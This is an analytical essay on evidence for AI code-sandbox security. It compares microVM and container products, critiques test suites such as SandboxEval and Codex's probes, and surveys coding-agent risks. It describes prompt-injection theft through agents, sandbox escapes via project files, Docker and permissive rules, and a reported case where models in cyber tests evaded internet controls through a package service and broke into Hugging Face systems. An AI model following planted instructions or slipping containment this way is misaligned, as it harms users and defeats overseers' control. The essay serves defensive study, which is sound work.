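gVisor's developers resist a simple ranking. They point out that emulating a device inside the host kernel can be more complex than handling a system call, and that the program supporting a virtual machine often runs without a sandbox of its own. On their account, virtualization hardware doesn't by itself make a system more or less secure. Firecracker meets the second concern with its jailer, but a buyer would have to check whether other microVM products do anything similar.

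### Five products compared

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) applies that kind of check to five products for running AI-written code. Three use microVMs, each built on a different engine: arrakis on Cloud Hypervisor, e2b on Firecracker, and microsandbox on libkrun. The other two are gVisor itself and daytona, which uses ordinary containers set up by the runc runtime.

The threat model comes from the UK AI Security Institute and assumes that one operator runs hostile code on infrastructure the operator trusts. It excludes attacks between customers of a shared service, leaks through the processor's internal design, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and live use of unpublished flaws. A cloud provider with many tenants would therefore need other evidence.

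Andronchik and Lokhmakov announce five genres of evidence but list only four:

- Measurements count something on a running system.
- Probes check for a known kind of hole in the default configuration.
- Composability tests ask whether an operator can add further layers of protection.
- Desk research covers vulnerability reports, release histories and public records of fuzzing.

The tests vary in strength. For the composability tests, the researchers observed which layers were already active, but inferred from source code whether an operator could add the others, without adding each one and checking that the product still ran. They left out replays of old exploits because a failed replay rules out only that exploit, not the class of flaw behind it.

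They ran everything on one Linux server with default settings. To count host system calls, they traced each product's process on the host while the sandbox ran a trivial command 100 times, and then a Python program with numerical libraries 100 times. To test reachability, they chose 14 "primitives", which are system calls, devices and special files involved in known families of kernel exploits and container escapes, and checked which ones code inside the sandbox could reach.

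| Product | Different host calls, trivial / heavier workload | Calls the filter allows | Reachable primitives, of 14 | Update position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | 5 / 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 12 | Same engine version for over 471 days |
| e2b | 13 / 13 | 55 | 7 | Same default version for 399 days if self-hosted, unknown in e2b's cloud |
| microsandbox | 22 / 25 | No filter | 11 | New engine version every 1 to 3 months |
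| gVisor | 33 / 41 | 84 | 5 | No lag |
| daytona | 57 / 62 | No filter | 11 | Current on the default installation |

The measures give conflicting results, most sharply for arrakis, which made the fewest different host calls but had the most reachable primitives. This is partly because the trace recorded only harmless workloads, which don't exercise forbidden paths, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed of normal use.

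The two counts also concern different kernels. When code in a microVM reaches one of the 14 primitives, the guest kernel usually handles it, and taking over the guest kernel is not an escape. In daytona, the host kernel handles it. Microsandbox and daytona both score 11, but an exploitable flaw behind one of those primitives would be far more serious in daytona. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that reachable does not mean exploitable, and that the outcome depends partly on the version of the guest kernel. They attribute e2b's lower score to Firecracker's filter, but the guest kernel's configuration is a more likely explanation, because the filter restricts the calls that Firecracker makes to the host, not the calls that a program makes to its guest kernel.

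One item on the arrakis list, a working virtualization device that sandboxed code can reach, also matters for the host. The code could probably use the device to start a nested virtual machine, which would exercise more of the host's code. The researchers checked this only with read-only queries. Removing the device would lower the count only from 12 to 11, but it might reduce the danger by more than that suggests.

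Daytona's figures result as much from a choice by its developers as from the general weakness of containers. Its software starts every container in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's default filter, although even that filter allows 361 system calls unconditionally. A separate set of 28 probes checked whether code in the sandbox could read details of the host. E2b and microsandbox leaked none, arrakis one, gVisor two, and Daytona ten, including the serial numbers of the host's disks.

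Of the filters whose size the researchers could read, Firecracker's is the smallest, and they had previously found no published escape from its virtual machines. In 2026, however, its developers published two flaws that could help an attacker cross the boundary. One was a memory error in the emulation of PCI, a standard way of connecting devices, and the other let an attacker overwrite host files through the jailer. Nobody had published a complete takeover of a host using either. Both flaws were in Firecracker's own code. Limiting its system calls can reduce the damage from such flaws but can't remove them.

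The PCI flaw shows how an attack surface can grow. In 2020 Agache and colleagues listed PCI among the features Firecracker deliberately left out, so the flaw was in a part that its developers added later. The filter has apparently grown too, from 24 system calls to 55, though the two counts may not use the same method. A claim based on a small attack surface therefore needs to specify a version, and someone has to check it again after each release.

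Once a flaw is public, updates can matter more than any of this. By May 2026, arrakis had missed 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, two of which fixed serious vulnerabilities. Firecracker's developers had fixed the PCI flaw, but e2b's default version for self-hosting still lacked the fix at least 44 days later. Daytona, which had the weakest isolation, was up to date. gVisor's developers fix flaws quietly and announce them afterwards. For the four vulnerabilities published since 2023, they released the fixed version 165 to 458 days before the announcement.

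### Why there is no total score

Andronchik and Lokhmakov judge each product separately on how well it resists escape, how little it reveals about the host, whether operators can add protection, and how quickly fixes arrive. They don't combine these results into one ranking because operators have different priorities, and good performance on one measure can't make up for a failure on another. For example, a strong boundary is of little use to an operator if the product leaves a known hole in it for months. No product gets a clear pass on all four measures, and only gVisor gets a clear pass on resistance to escape.

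Microsandbox would rank first by number of clear passes, with three, but its escape result is hard to judge because almost nobody has published evidence about its engine, libkrun. Libkrun had no published vulnerabilities, but it also had no public fuzzing program, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it. They therefore leave it out of the vulnerability ranking and describe its remaining flaws as unmeasured.

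Their reasoning is sound. The absence of reported vulnerabilities has at least three possible explanations: the engine has no flaws, nobody has looked hard, or developers fixed flaws without announcing them. It is evidence of safety only if flaws would probably have led to reports. Suppose a heavily studied engine with serious flaws would have a 90% chance of producing a report within two years. Two years without one would then be strong evidence in the engine's favour. If the chance is 5% for an engine that few people study, two years without a report is 95% likely even when the flaws exist, and should hardly change anyone's opinion. Runc had four published vulnerabilities in the same two years, all relevant to escapes, which is a poor record but gives operators something to assess.

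### An openly architectural case

Newer products may have only their design to offer as a security argument. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs and states that "the security argument is architectural". The agent interacts with the microVM's reduced Linux kernel, so to reach the host, a hostile agent would have to break out of the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the microVM.

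The threat model treats the agent as an attacker with full privileges inside the sandbox, whether prompt injection or the model's own mistake made it dangerous. It separates the southern boundary, between the sandbox and the host, from the northern boundary, between the sandbox and the network. The southern boundary protects the host's software and any files the user has not shared. The northern boundary protects shared files from theft and outsiders from attack. Prasakis acknowledges that SideKernel's controls don't cover the two equally. This matters for the claim about project files because those files are already inside the sandbox, so keeping them off the internet depends on the northern boundary, even though a stronger southern boundary would protect the rest of the laptop.

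Prasakis ranks microVMs above containers but makes no such claim about Seatbelt, Apple's process-level tool, because that comparison depends on the threat model and would need a separate study. Prasakis also tests several sandboxes for 23 capabilities, such as sharing files with the host, but these all concern usability, so the scores are not evidence of security.

Prasakis's description of the host's kernel as "not reachable" is still too strong. gVisor's developers note that the program running a virtual machine still makes calls to the host on the guest's behalf, so "not directly reachable" would be accurate. Prasakis argues from the design, as some papers in the ten-year survey of sandboxing research did, but says so, which lets readers see that nobody has yet tested the boundary.

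### From a surface to a probability

Critics object that nobody has an agreed way to convert the size of an attack surface into a probability of escape. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose exploitable flaws occur at random in reachable code, with an average of d flaws per thousand lines. The chance that n thousand lines contain at least one flaw is then

1 − e^(−dn).

Firecracker has roughly 50,000 lines of code and QEMU roughly 1.4 million. If all of the code is reachable and there is one exploitable flaw per million lines, a program of Firecracker's size has about a 5% chance of containing one, and a program of QEMU's size about 75%. If there are a hundred per million lines, both chances are over 99%, and an attacker can expect to find a way through either program. The same reduction in size could therefore be very valuable or nearly worthless, depending on the density of exploitable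 flaws, which nobody knows.

Kernel bugs aren't spread evenly. Agache and colleagues cite a study by Li and others, which found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, and they believe Firecracker relies mostly on such code. This gives them a reason to expect fewer flaws per line on the paths Firecracker uses, but it isn't a measurement of those paths and doesn't cover mistakes in Firecracker itself.

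Engineers can sometimes show that a smaller attack surface makes a system more secure without estimating any probabilities. If an operator blocks 50 system calls on an otherwise unchanged container, every attack that still works would also have worked before, however many flaws there are.

This view is less reliable for comparing different products. gVisor limits the attacker's access to the Linux kernel by putting another program, the Sentry, in front of it, and the Sentry can have flaws that Linux lacks. Firecracker likewise replaces QEMU with new code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that a small surface limits which code an attacker can reach but not how many flaws that code contains. Comparing two designs therefore requires evidence about the quality of the code as well as its size.

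### Evidence from people trying to break it

Supporters of this view reply that such evidence exists, because people attack these systems all the time. The most systematic source is fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. Of the engines in the comparison, only gVisor has a continuous fuzzing program with public results. The Linux kernel has one too. Both programs use the fuzzer syzkaller, which has produced over 5,000 bug reports, according to a survey that Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite.

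Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing programs, including one for the virtual disk, but their public automated checks only compiled these programs and did not run them. In 2026 a researcher from the Qubes OS security team found a serious memory error in the virtual disk by manual audit. Andronchik and Lokhmakov suggest that running the fuzzer might have exposed it. They found no public fuzzer for Firecracker. They think AWS probably runs its own internally, but only AWS could use the resulting evidence.

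Fuzzing records are also hard to interpret. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced five published vulnerabilities in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor and found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. This doesn't show that fuzzing failed, because developers may fix what a fuzzer finds before anyone publishes a vulnerability. Flaws can also remain after a long fuzzing campaign. KernelGPT, a 2025 project that used GPT-4 to describe system calls for syzkaller, led to the discovery of 24 previously unknown bugs in the Linux kernel.

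Bug bounties, which are standing rewards for reporting flaws, fit gVisor's idea of security as cost. If a company offers a large reward for a working escape and nobody claims it for years, an escape is probably hard to find, at least for people who would sell it to that company. An attacker who can earn more elsewhere has no reason to claim the reward. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not include bounties in their comparison, so it gives no price for an escape from any of the five products.

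An attack can also become cheaper without any change to the sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite Wei and colleagues, who improved an AI agent's results on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% for at most $36 of computing. An unclaimed reward from 2023 is therefore weaker evidence about attackers in 2026 than about attackers in 2023.

Lambda is the best example of long exposure. AWS has used Firecracker there since 2018, and by 2020 the service handled trillions of requests a month for hundreds of thousands of customers, any of whom could upload arbitrary programs. Most of those requests came from customers who weren't trying to escape. Under a common statistical rule, if n independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n. Here n includes only serious escape attempts, not all requests, and Agache and colleagues don't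 report how many there were. The attempts also aren't independent, since an attacker who finds one working method can reuse it on every server that runs the same version.

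## The view that targeted control tests are the practical evidence

The operator of a sandbox can attempt forbidden actions in their own copy and record which ones succeed, but can't know how many serious attackers have tried and failed to escape from other people's copies. Supporters of control tests think these tests are the best evidence most teams will ever have, because they concern the sandbox the team runs.

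Their main argument is that sandboxes often fail because of how they are configured. A proof such as seL4's assumes a particular configuration, and an architecture paper describes what the designers intended. Neither helps an operator find out whether a recent change to a settings file removed a layer of protection. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. It also cites a study of an OpenAI service whose sandbox did not separate the files of different sessions, so code in one session could read files that a user had uploaded in another.

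A sandbox's behaviour can differ greatly from its settings, as a flaw in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime package shows. According to the GitHub security advisory *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025), the package did not properly enforce its network limits when the policy listed no permitted domains. A user who wanted no network access would naturally leave that list empty, so the strictest setting could protect less than a looser one. Attempting one connection with an empty list would probably have exposed the problem in seconds.

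Results can also differ between machines that run the same version of a tool. OpenAI's *fix*, a May 2025 change to how its coding agent Codex starts sandboxed commands on Linux, limits file access with a kernel feature called Landlock, set to "best effort" mode. If a kernel is too old to support some of the limits, Codex applies the others and continues. It reports an error only if the kernel enforces none of them. A test therefore has to run on a machine with the older kernel, not only on the developers' newest one, to show which limits are missing.

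Tests are also easy enough to repeat after every change. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) described a fault in how Codex combined its file and network settings. Codex still made most sandbox decisions from an older, combined setting that could not represent some combinations, such as unrestricted file access with restricted network access. It could therefore choose the wrong sandbox behaviour even when the user's settings were correct. The programmers fixed this and extended the automated tests. Ten on-off settings give 1,024 combinations, too many to review by hand, but a program can try many of them overnight.

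### Four kinds of test

A configuration check compares a sandbox's settings with what they should be. It relies on the sandbox enforcing those settings. On Anthropic's package, such a check would have found an empty list of domains and passed. It also relies on the person who wrote it understanding the settings. Under the allowlist rules in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, one asterisk before a domain name permits its subdomains but not the domain itself, while two asterisks permit both. Someone who forgets the difference could approve a list that permits more than they meant.

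A probe tests a running sandbox by attempting one forbidden action or checking for one known kind of hole. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's reachability tests were probes. Anyone relying on a probe assumes that the attempt would succeed if nothing stopped it, and that one attempt represents others like it. A blocked connection to one website is evidence about other websites only if the same rule governs them.

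Developers write a regression test after fixing a flaw so they can detect if a later change brings it back. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a flaw in the sandbox protection of Codex's settings folder inside a project. The sandbox protected the folder once it existed, but the write that created it could bypass the protection. The programmers blocked that write too and added tests that attempt it. Such tests catch the flaw only if it returns in a form that the same attempt still triggers, so they would miss a similar flaw affecting another folder.

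In a penetration test, skilled testers have a fixed amount of time to find any way out of the sandbox. SandboxEscapeBench is a related exercise with language models as the attackers. Only open-ended work of this kind is likely to find a hole that nobody had listed. It relies on the testers being about as skilled and persistent as the attacker in the threat model, and it costs too much to repeat after every change. Of the four, probes and regression tests are the closest to control tests in the strict sense.

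### SandboxEval

Measuring how well a language model writes programs usually requires running them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an early sandbox for this at OpenAI, which used gVisor to protect the host and firewall rules to block every connection except those needed to control the experiment. Rabin and colleagues at the UL Research Institutes noticed that some researchers ran generated code on personal laptops with few or no protections, and wanted other researchers to be able to check whether a setup like OpenAI's works.

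The SandboxEval suite has 51 tests. Machine learning researchers, software engineers and infrastructure specialists chose the scenarios together, and the suite's developers wrote each test by hand in Python. They assumed only that the sandbox runs on Linux.

They tried it on an instance of Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff lets users upload their own analysis code and runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. Each piece of untrusted code runs in its own container on gVisor, with an ordinary user's permissions, limits on time and resources, and read-only copies of any data it needs. A network policy blocks all traffic except connections to a few addresses inside the cluster that Kubernetes requires.

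Each test could have one of three outcomes. "Accessed" means the code ran and returned the expected result. "Denied" means the code did not return the expected result, or it encountered a permission error. "Unknown" means the researchers could not tell.

| Category | Tests | Examples of what they attempt | Outcome on Dyff |
|---|---|---|---|
| System information | 10 | Read details of the processor, users and environment variables | 7 accessed; sensors, users and processes denied |
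| Directories | 6 | List everything in the working, parent and root directories | Accessed |
| File metadata | 3 | Read owners and permissions | Accessed |
| File structure, contents and privileges | 17 | Create, change, run or delete files, or change their owner | Could write only in /proc and /tmp |
| External communication | 8 | Look up a name, fetch a web page, send an email, upload to cloud storage | All denied |
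| Dangerous operations | 7 | Fill the disk, gain administrator access, shut the system down | All denied |

A result of "accessed" doesn't always mean something is wrong. Programs often need the time zone, for example, and most of the system information the tests obtained described only the container. Rabin and colleagues included such items so engineers could discuss what a container needs and withhold the rest. The list of directories let them check that none offered an easy way to interfere with the host.

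The most useful finding concerned environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts. On Dyff these included keys, IP addresses and cryptographic hashes. The tests could read them without defeating gVisor because the deployment had given them to the container. A proof of gVisor's isolation would not have covered this mistake, if it was one. The result led to a review of whether the container needed the variables, but Rabin and colleagues don't report whether any of the keys would have been useful to an attacker.

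### What "Denied" can hide

Rabin and colleagues assumed Dyff might be badly misconfigured, so they ran their tests in ways that avoided real damage. They ran read-only tests directly, checked the user's permissions instead of changing files, and used proxy checks for dangerous operations. For example, code that can write random bytes into a directory might be able to fill the disk, so the researchers could test for that risk without filling it. This was sensible on a working platform, but they acknowledge that a proxy check doesn't guarantee what the real action would do.

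Still, the proxies make some results hard to interpret. The results table lists disk exhaustion as denied, although the code could write to /tmp. Dyff's resource limits would presumably stop a program before it filled the disk, but nobody observed this. The table also lists occupying resources as denied, although users can run intensive tasks for long periods. "Denied" here seems to mean that the limits would protect other users. Confirming that would require running such a task and measuring its effect on other containers.

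The file counts have the same problem. A search ten levels deep found 527 readable files and 5,901 writable ones. It is odd that a user could change eleven times as many files as they could read, and the paper doesn't explain why. A permission check shows what the system's records allow, which may not match what happens when a program tries to write.

The definition of "Denied" is a more serious problem. A test can fail to return the expected result because the sandbox stopped it, but also because of a typo, a missing library, an expired password or a server outage. Under the stated definition, a broken test could look like a working control. The published results include no "Unknown" entries.

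Rabin and colleagues asked three versions of Code Llama, a family of models for writing code, to generate ten tests for each scenario. On average, only 16.47% of the output was valid Python, or 40.13% after the researchers removed explanatory text. The models produced at least one valid test for every scenario, but most still couldn't run properly because of missing imports, bad indentation or dummy arguments. The researchers therefore used handwritten tests instead. If they had counted errors such as a missing import as "Denied", Dyff would have looked more secure the more tests were broken.

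Even correct tests may not be independent. Most of the eight communication tests contact a named service, which usually requires looking up its address first. If a sandbox blocked only the lookups, web requests, file transfers and emails would all fail, while a connection straight to a numeric address might work. Eight results of "Denied" could then reflect one block. Dyff's deny-all policy should also stop connections to numeric addresses, but confirming that requires a separate test.

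A positive control runs the same test where the action is allowed, to show that the test can succeed. Runs on the researchers' laptop partly served this purpose. All the communication tests succeeded there, as did the tests that forced a restart or shutdown. This showed that the code worked, the outside servers were responding and the passwords were valid, which greatly strengthens the results on Dyff.

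Comparing the laptop with Dyff doesn't establish which difference between the two machines made the tests fail on Dyff. The laptop may have had libraries that Dyff's container lacked, or a user with more privileges. If the container had no email library, the email test would have failed on Dyff even without a network policy. A closer control would run the same container on Dyff with only the network policy removed. If the tests then succeeded, the policy would be the likely reason they had failed before.

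Rabin and colleagues state that their scenarios do not cover the full range of malicious activity, and that results might differ in another deployment or in a language other than Python. The scenarios also omit attacks on the sandbox's own code. None of the 51 descriptions involves exploiting a flaw in gVisor or the host kernel, the kind of escape that a small attack surface is supposed to make difficult. The suite mostly tests whether somebody has set up the protections, and much less whether a skilled attacker could break them.

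### The tests that come with Codex

OpenAI publishes the tests for Codex's Linux sandbox along with its code. The May 2025 version contains seven network probes. Each runs an ordinary network program inside the sandbox and checks its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Zero means the program succeeded, and the probe passes on any other number. That includes the number for a missing program, because the programmers wanted the suite to run on machines with little software installed. On a machine with none of the necessary programs, all seven probes would pass without testing the network limits.

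At least three of the seven tests could pass without any sandbox. Two try to connect to a web server on the same machine, which fails anyway if no server is running there. Another tries to log in to GitHub over SSH, a remote login protocol. GitHub doesn't provide ordinary login sessions, so the program returns an error code even for a user with a valid account. The other four fetch a page in two ways, ping a public address and look up a name. They are better evidence when the programs they use are installed and the network is working.

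The suite tests file access more carefully than network access. It checks that a command can list a system folder and write to a permitted one, and that it can't write elsewhere. The first two checks are positive controls, which would fail if the sandbox stopped every program from starting. The May 2025 network probes have no positive control. An earlier change, OpenAI's *[codex-rs] More fine-grained sandbox flag support on Linux*, lists all 11 tests of the time as passing, followed by an unfinished task to confirm that a command can reach the network when only the file limits are on.

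Testing a permitted action could also have exposed a mistake in the network filter. According to the programmers' comment in the May 2025 code, one rule lets a program create local sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, and refuses all other kinds. The rule actually does the opposite. The seven probes couldn't reveal this because other rules in the filter refuse any attempt to connect or send, so the network block still worked. But a test that expected a local socket to open would have failed.

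Developers can also mistake an empty test run for a successful one. The test file compiles only on Linux, so a test run on a Mac can pass without including any of the file's tests. In another change, an OpenAI programmer who works on a Mac complained that Linux-only code isn't built there by default, which means building it in Docker or waiting for the automated checks.

The test suite has grown with the product. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a mode in which commands can reach the network only through a proxy, along with a separate test file. If Codex finds no usable proxy, it stops instead of leaving the network open. OpenAI also describes two ways of sandboxing commands on Linux, an older default and a newer one that users must turn on during its rollout. Test results for one may not apply to the other.

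Docker's *run an agent*, a guide to running coding agents in microVMs, takes users through a simple positive control. The user sees the proxy block a request, changes the policy to allow it, and tries again. If the request succeeds after that single change, the policy probably blocked the first attempt. The guide's terminals are simulated, so a reader has to repeat the steps on a real machine to learn anything about that machine.

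### Designing a test of "no network access"

Suppose a developer wants evidence that code in a sandbox cannot send the project's files to the internet. The sandbox runs an agent's commands on a laptop, and the developer has left the network allowlist empty, so the sandbox should block all network access.

The developer puts a harmless marker file in the project and sets up a server elsewhere that records everything it receives. In each attempt, a program tries to send the server a copy of the marker with a new random number attached. The developer judges the result from the server's record. The program's exit code would be weaker evidence, since a program can report an error after sending the data.

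The developer tries each route with the network limit off, then on, then off again. Everything else stays the same, including the installed programs and file limits. The last run checks that the server did not fail during the test.

| Marker arrives with the limit off | Marker arrives with the limit on | Result for this route |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Blocked |
| Yes | Yes | The limit failed |
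| No | No | No result |
| No | Yes | The test itself has a fault |

The developer also needs a list of routes, because "the network" is not one thing. A reasonable list for this laptop would be:

- A direct connection to a numeric address, over IPv4, the older internet addressing system.
- The same over IPv6, the newer one. Some firewalls have separate rules for the two.
- A web request to a named site through the sandbox's proxy.
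- A name lookup. Willison tried a tool called httpjail with Codex and found that the one permitted host worked while other sites failed. By default, though, httpjail permits all name lookups, so blocked web requests are no evidence about this route.
- A message over UDP, which sends data without first opening a connection. The example of network limits in Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* covers only TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic. The corresponding example in a later edition of the Linux kernel documentation adds UDP.
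- A ping.
- A connection to a program on the laptop outside the sandbox, which might pass the data on. Codex has a separate setting for local destinations, so a block on public sites doesn't settle this one. Here the receiver runs on the laptop instead of on the distant server.

Suppose the developer makes three attempts per route in each condition, and no marker arrives while the limit is on. That looks like seven blocked routes. But the home network doesn't support IPv6, so the IPv6 attempts also fail with the limit off, and they are no evidence about the sandbox. Without the positive control, the developer would have reported a limit that nobody had tested. Six routes remain, with 18 attempts while the limit was on. The developer could then write:

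> With this version of the tool, on this laptop and with an empty allowlist, sandboxed commands tried 18 times to deliver a marker file over six listed routes and failed every time. The same attempts all succeeded immediately before and after, when the network limit was off. Testing over IPv6 gave no result.

This is much narrower than "the sandbox blocks network access". An allowlist with one entry needs a separate test, since Anthropic's package went wrong only when the list was empty. The result also doesn't cover the agent's built-in web tools, files that other programs run later, or covert channels. Making three attempts per route guards against a lost message or a brief network fault, but more attempts would reveal little about untested routes.

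## The view that isolating the code is not enough for software agents

Some security researchers think most of the danger from software agents comes from what these network tests leave out, including built-in web tools and files that other programs run later. A coding agent needs permission to read a project, change files, use credentials and contact services. An attacker who can influence the agent can use those permissions to do harm without escaping the sandbox. These researchers think the boundary should enclose everything that the code's output and permissions can reach, not just the running code.

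### The confused deputy

The idea is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept statistics about its own use, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

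Every check worked as designed. The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the compiler made the request. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission for the directory. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for each file.

Checking file names would not have solved this, because the compiler was written before the directory was named, sensitive files could be added there later, and some users might have good reason to send output there. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user without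 a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

A coding agent can be a confused deputy when it uses its owner's permissions to carry out a stranger's instructions. An editor extension that runs with the owner's permissions and acts on a file the agent wrote can also be one, and a network service that fetches whatever an agent asks for can too. Capabilities suit the extension and the service better than the agent, because a language model does not reliably separate its user's instructions from everyone else's. The compiler, by contrast, could have used a different capability for statistics and for debugging output, because its code always kept the two apart.

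### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally. The model receives all the text as one sequence and can't reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from an attacker's.

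The agent on the developer's laptop can easily meet all three. Suppose its allowlist contains only a code-hosting site where anyone can post, and a package's documentation contains a hidden instruction to copy the project's passwords into a public comment there. The sandbox lets the agent read the project, and the proxy lets it connect to the site. If the model follows the instruction, the passwords become public without the agent breaking any sandbox or proxy rule.

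Researchers have demonstrated this repeatedly on real products. Willison describes a GitHub tool for agents that met all three conditions by itself, because it could read public issues written by strangers, read private code, and publish proposed changes. He also reports that the security company PromptArmor showed that a doctored web page could lead Google's Antigravity to collect credentials and code from a project and send them out through its own browser tool.

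Removing any one of the conditions prevents this kind of theft. Filtering out malicious text is less dependable. Willison notes that sellers of filters often claim to catch about 95% of attacks. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 20 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Vendors have usually responded to such reports by blocking the route by which data could leave. That doesn't protect a user who combines one company's email tool with another's web tool, because neither company controls the combination.

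The three conditions are about theft, which limits their use as a general test. An agent with no network access can still corrupt a project, or add a file to it that does damage when something else runs it.

### Files that other programs run

Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring agents on developers' machines, published a set of such cases in July 2026. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

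In the most common pattern, the agent writes a file inside the project, which it is allowed to do. Later, an editor extension or another program outside the sandbox reads that file and runs what it specifies, with the developer's full permissions. Such programs are common because developers have long used project files to automate building, testing and checking a project. The programs' designers assumed that a person had written those files and that colleagues would review them.

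| Class of failure | Findings and products | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files that work as code | 4: three in Cursor, one in Antigravity | A program outside the sandbox ran something the agent had written or changed | Cursor fixed its three; Google lowered the severity of the other |
| Powerful local services | 1: Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could pass work to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox | Cursor fixed it |
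| Commands trusted by name | 1: Codex | A command on the "safe" list could do harm with certain arguments | OpenAI fixed it and paid a reward |
| Rules that allow by default | 1: Antigravity | The sandbox blocked only listed actions and missed some that ran code outside it | Google lowered its severity |

Cursor treated these problems as serious and rated one of the project-file flaws 8.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale, according to *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026). Google accepted both reports it received as valid but judged the flaws hard to exploit, because the developer would have to fall for a trick or trust a project containing hidden instructions. Google did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The article also includes Pillar's response that trusting such a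 project is exactly the everyday risk these agents introduce.

In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Pillar Security gives the agent an explicit instruction in its demonstrations, because that is easiest to reproduce, and argues that hidden text in a document would work too. The demonstrations show that an attack can work once somebody has misled the agent, which is enough to refute a claim that sandboxed code "cannot" run commands on the laptop. They don't measure how often hidden text would mislead the agent. Google's judgement about urgency depends on that rate, which nobody has reported.

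It is also unclear whether the Docker finding was fixed in all three products. Cohen and colleagues list it as fixed in all of them, but the advisory they cite is Cursor's. Pillar Security describes the outcome for Codex, which had the same exposure, as "not intended, but not a bug either".

The Next Web's headline, that researchers got out without breaking the sandboxes, is accurate for the four project-file findings but not for the case where the sandbox's rules allowed actions by default. That flaw was in the sandbox itself, and stricter rules would have fixed it.

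The usual safeguard is to ask the developer to approve each command, but NVIDIA warns that people who see many approval requests start accepting them without reading. Even careful reading may not be enough. Docker, which sells a competing sandbox, describes an older Cursor flaw in which hidden text could make the agent quietly change environment variables. The developer would then see an accurate request to run an ordinary command, and approving it would run the attacker's code.

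### When a permitted service is the way out

Permission to contact a service can fail in the same way as permission to write a file. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out mainly through a service that the sandboxes could contact to install software packages. The service had internet access, and the models manipulated it into sending requests for them. OpenAI also reports that the sandbox itself failed when two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, although network rules still stopped the second agent until it exploited the package service.

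GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that if a workload can take over a service on its allowlist, it can reach everything that service can reach. People who write allowlists usually consider what data could leave through each entry, but they also need to consider what would happen if the sandboxed code gained control of the service. The claim "this code has no internet access" depended on the security of the package service, so that service was part of the trusted computing base.

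GitLab recommends letting such a service contact only the package sites it needs, blocking the administrative functions that a client installing packages never uses, and monitoring for unusual traffic. It also advises operators to protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as they would protect one directly on the internet.

### Controls around the agent

NVIDIA bases its three required controls, on network access, writing outside the project and changes to configuration files, on its security team's experience with attacks and reports no experiment. The team arranges the decisions in order:

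1. The organization bans access to certain critical files, and no user can override the ban.
2. The agent may read and write freely inside the project, except for configuration files.
3. The organization permits particular exceptions, such as reading one key that a task needs.
4. The sandbox refuses everything else unless the user approves that specific action. One approval must not cover later repeats.

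Pillar's findings are a rough test of this list. The block on changing configuration files would probably have stopped the cases where the agent wrote automation settings into the project. It might not have stopped the case where Cursor's Python extension ran a program from the project's own Python environment. That program isn't a configuration file in the usual sense, and an agent that installs packages has ordinary reasons to change the files around it.

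One of NVIDIA's recommended controls deals with that case more directly by running the entire editor, and everything it starts, inside the sandbox. The extension could still run the altered program, but the program would have no more authority than the agent. NVIDIA makes this control optional, but the Cursor finding is a good reason to require it for editors whose extensions run project files automatically. Some extensions that need files or services outside the sandbox may stop working.

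NVIDIA also recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's reach and supplying them some other way. For example, a proxy outside the sandbox could add a password to a request after it leaves the sandbox. The agent then can't reveal the password, but it can still misuse the account, because the proxy will add the password to harmful requests too.

### Separating the stages of a task

Even with these controls, a single agent meets all three of Willison's conditions whenever a task needs them. Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Sandlock* that no single sandbox can separate these conditions, because a legitimate step often needs private data, outside text and a network connection together. They propose dividing the task into stages with different permissions, so that no stage both sees untrusted content and has network access.

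Sandlock is a process-level sandbox for Linux that needs no administrator rights. Each stage runs as a separate group of processes under its own rules and passes data to the next stage through a pipe, a one-way channel provided by the kernel. The kernel enforces fixed rules such as which folders a stage may read. A supervising program outside the stage makes decisions at run time, such as whether the address in a connection request is on the allowlist.

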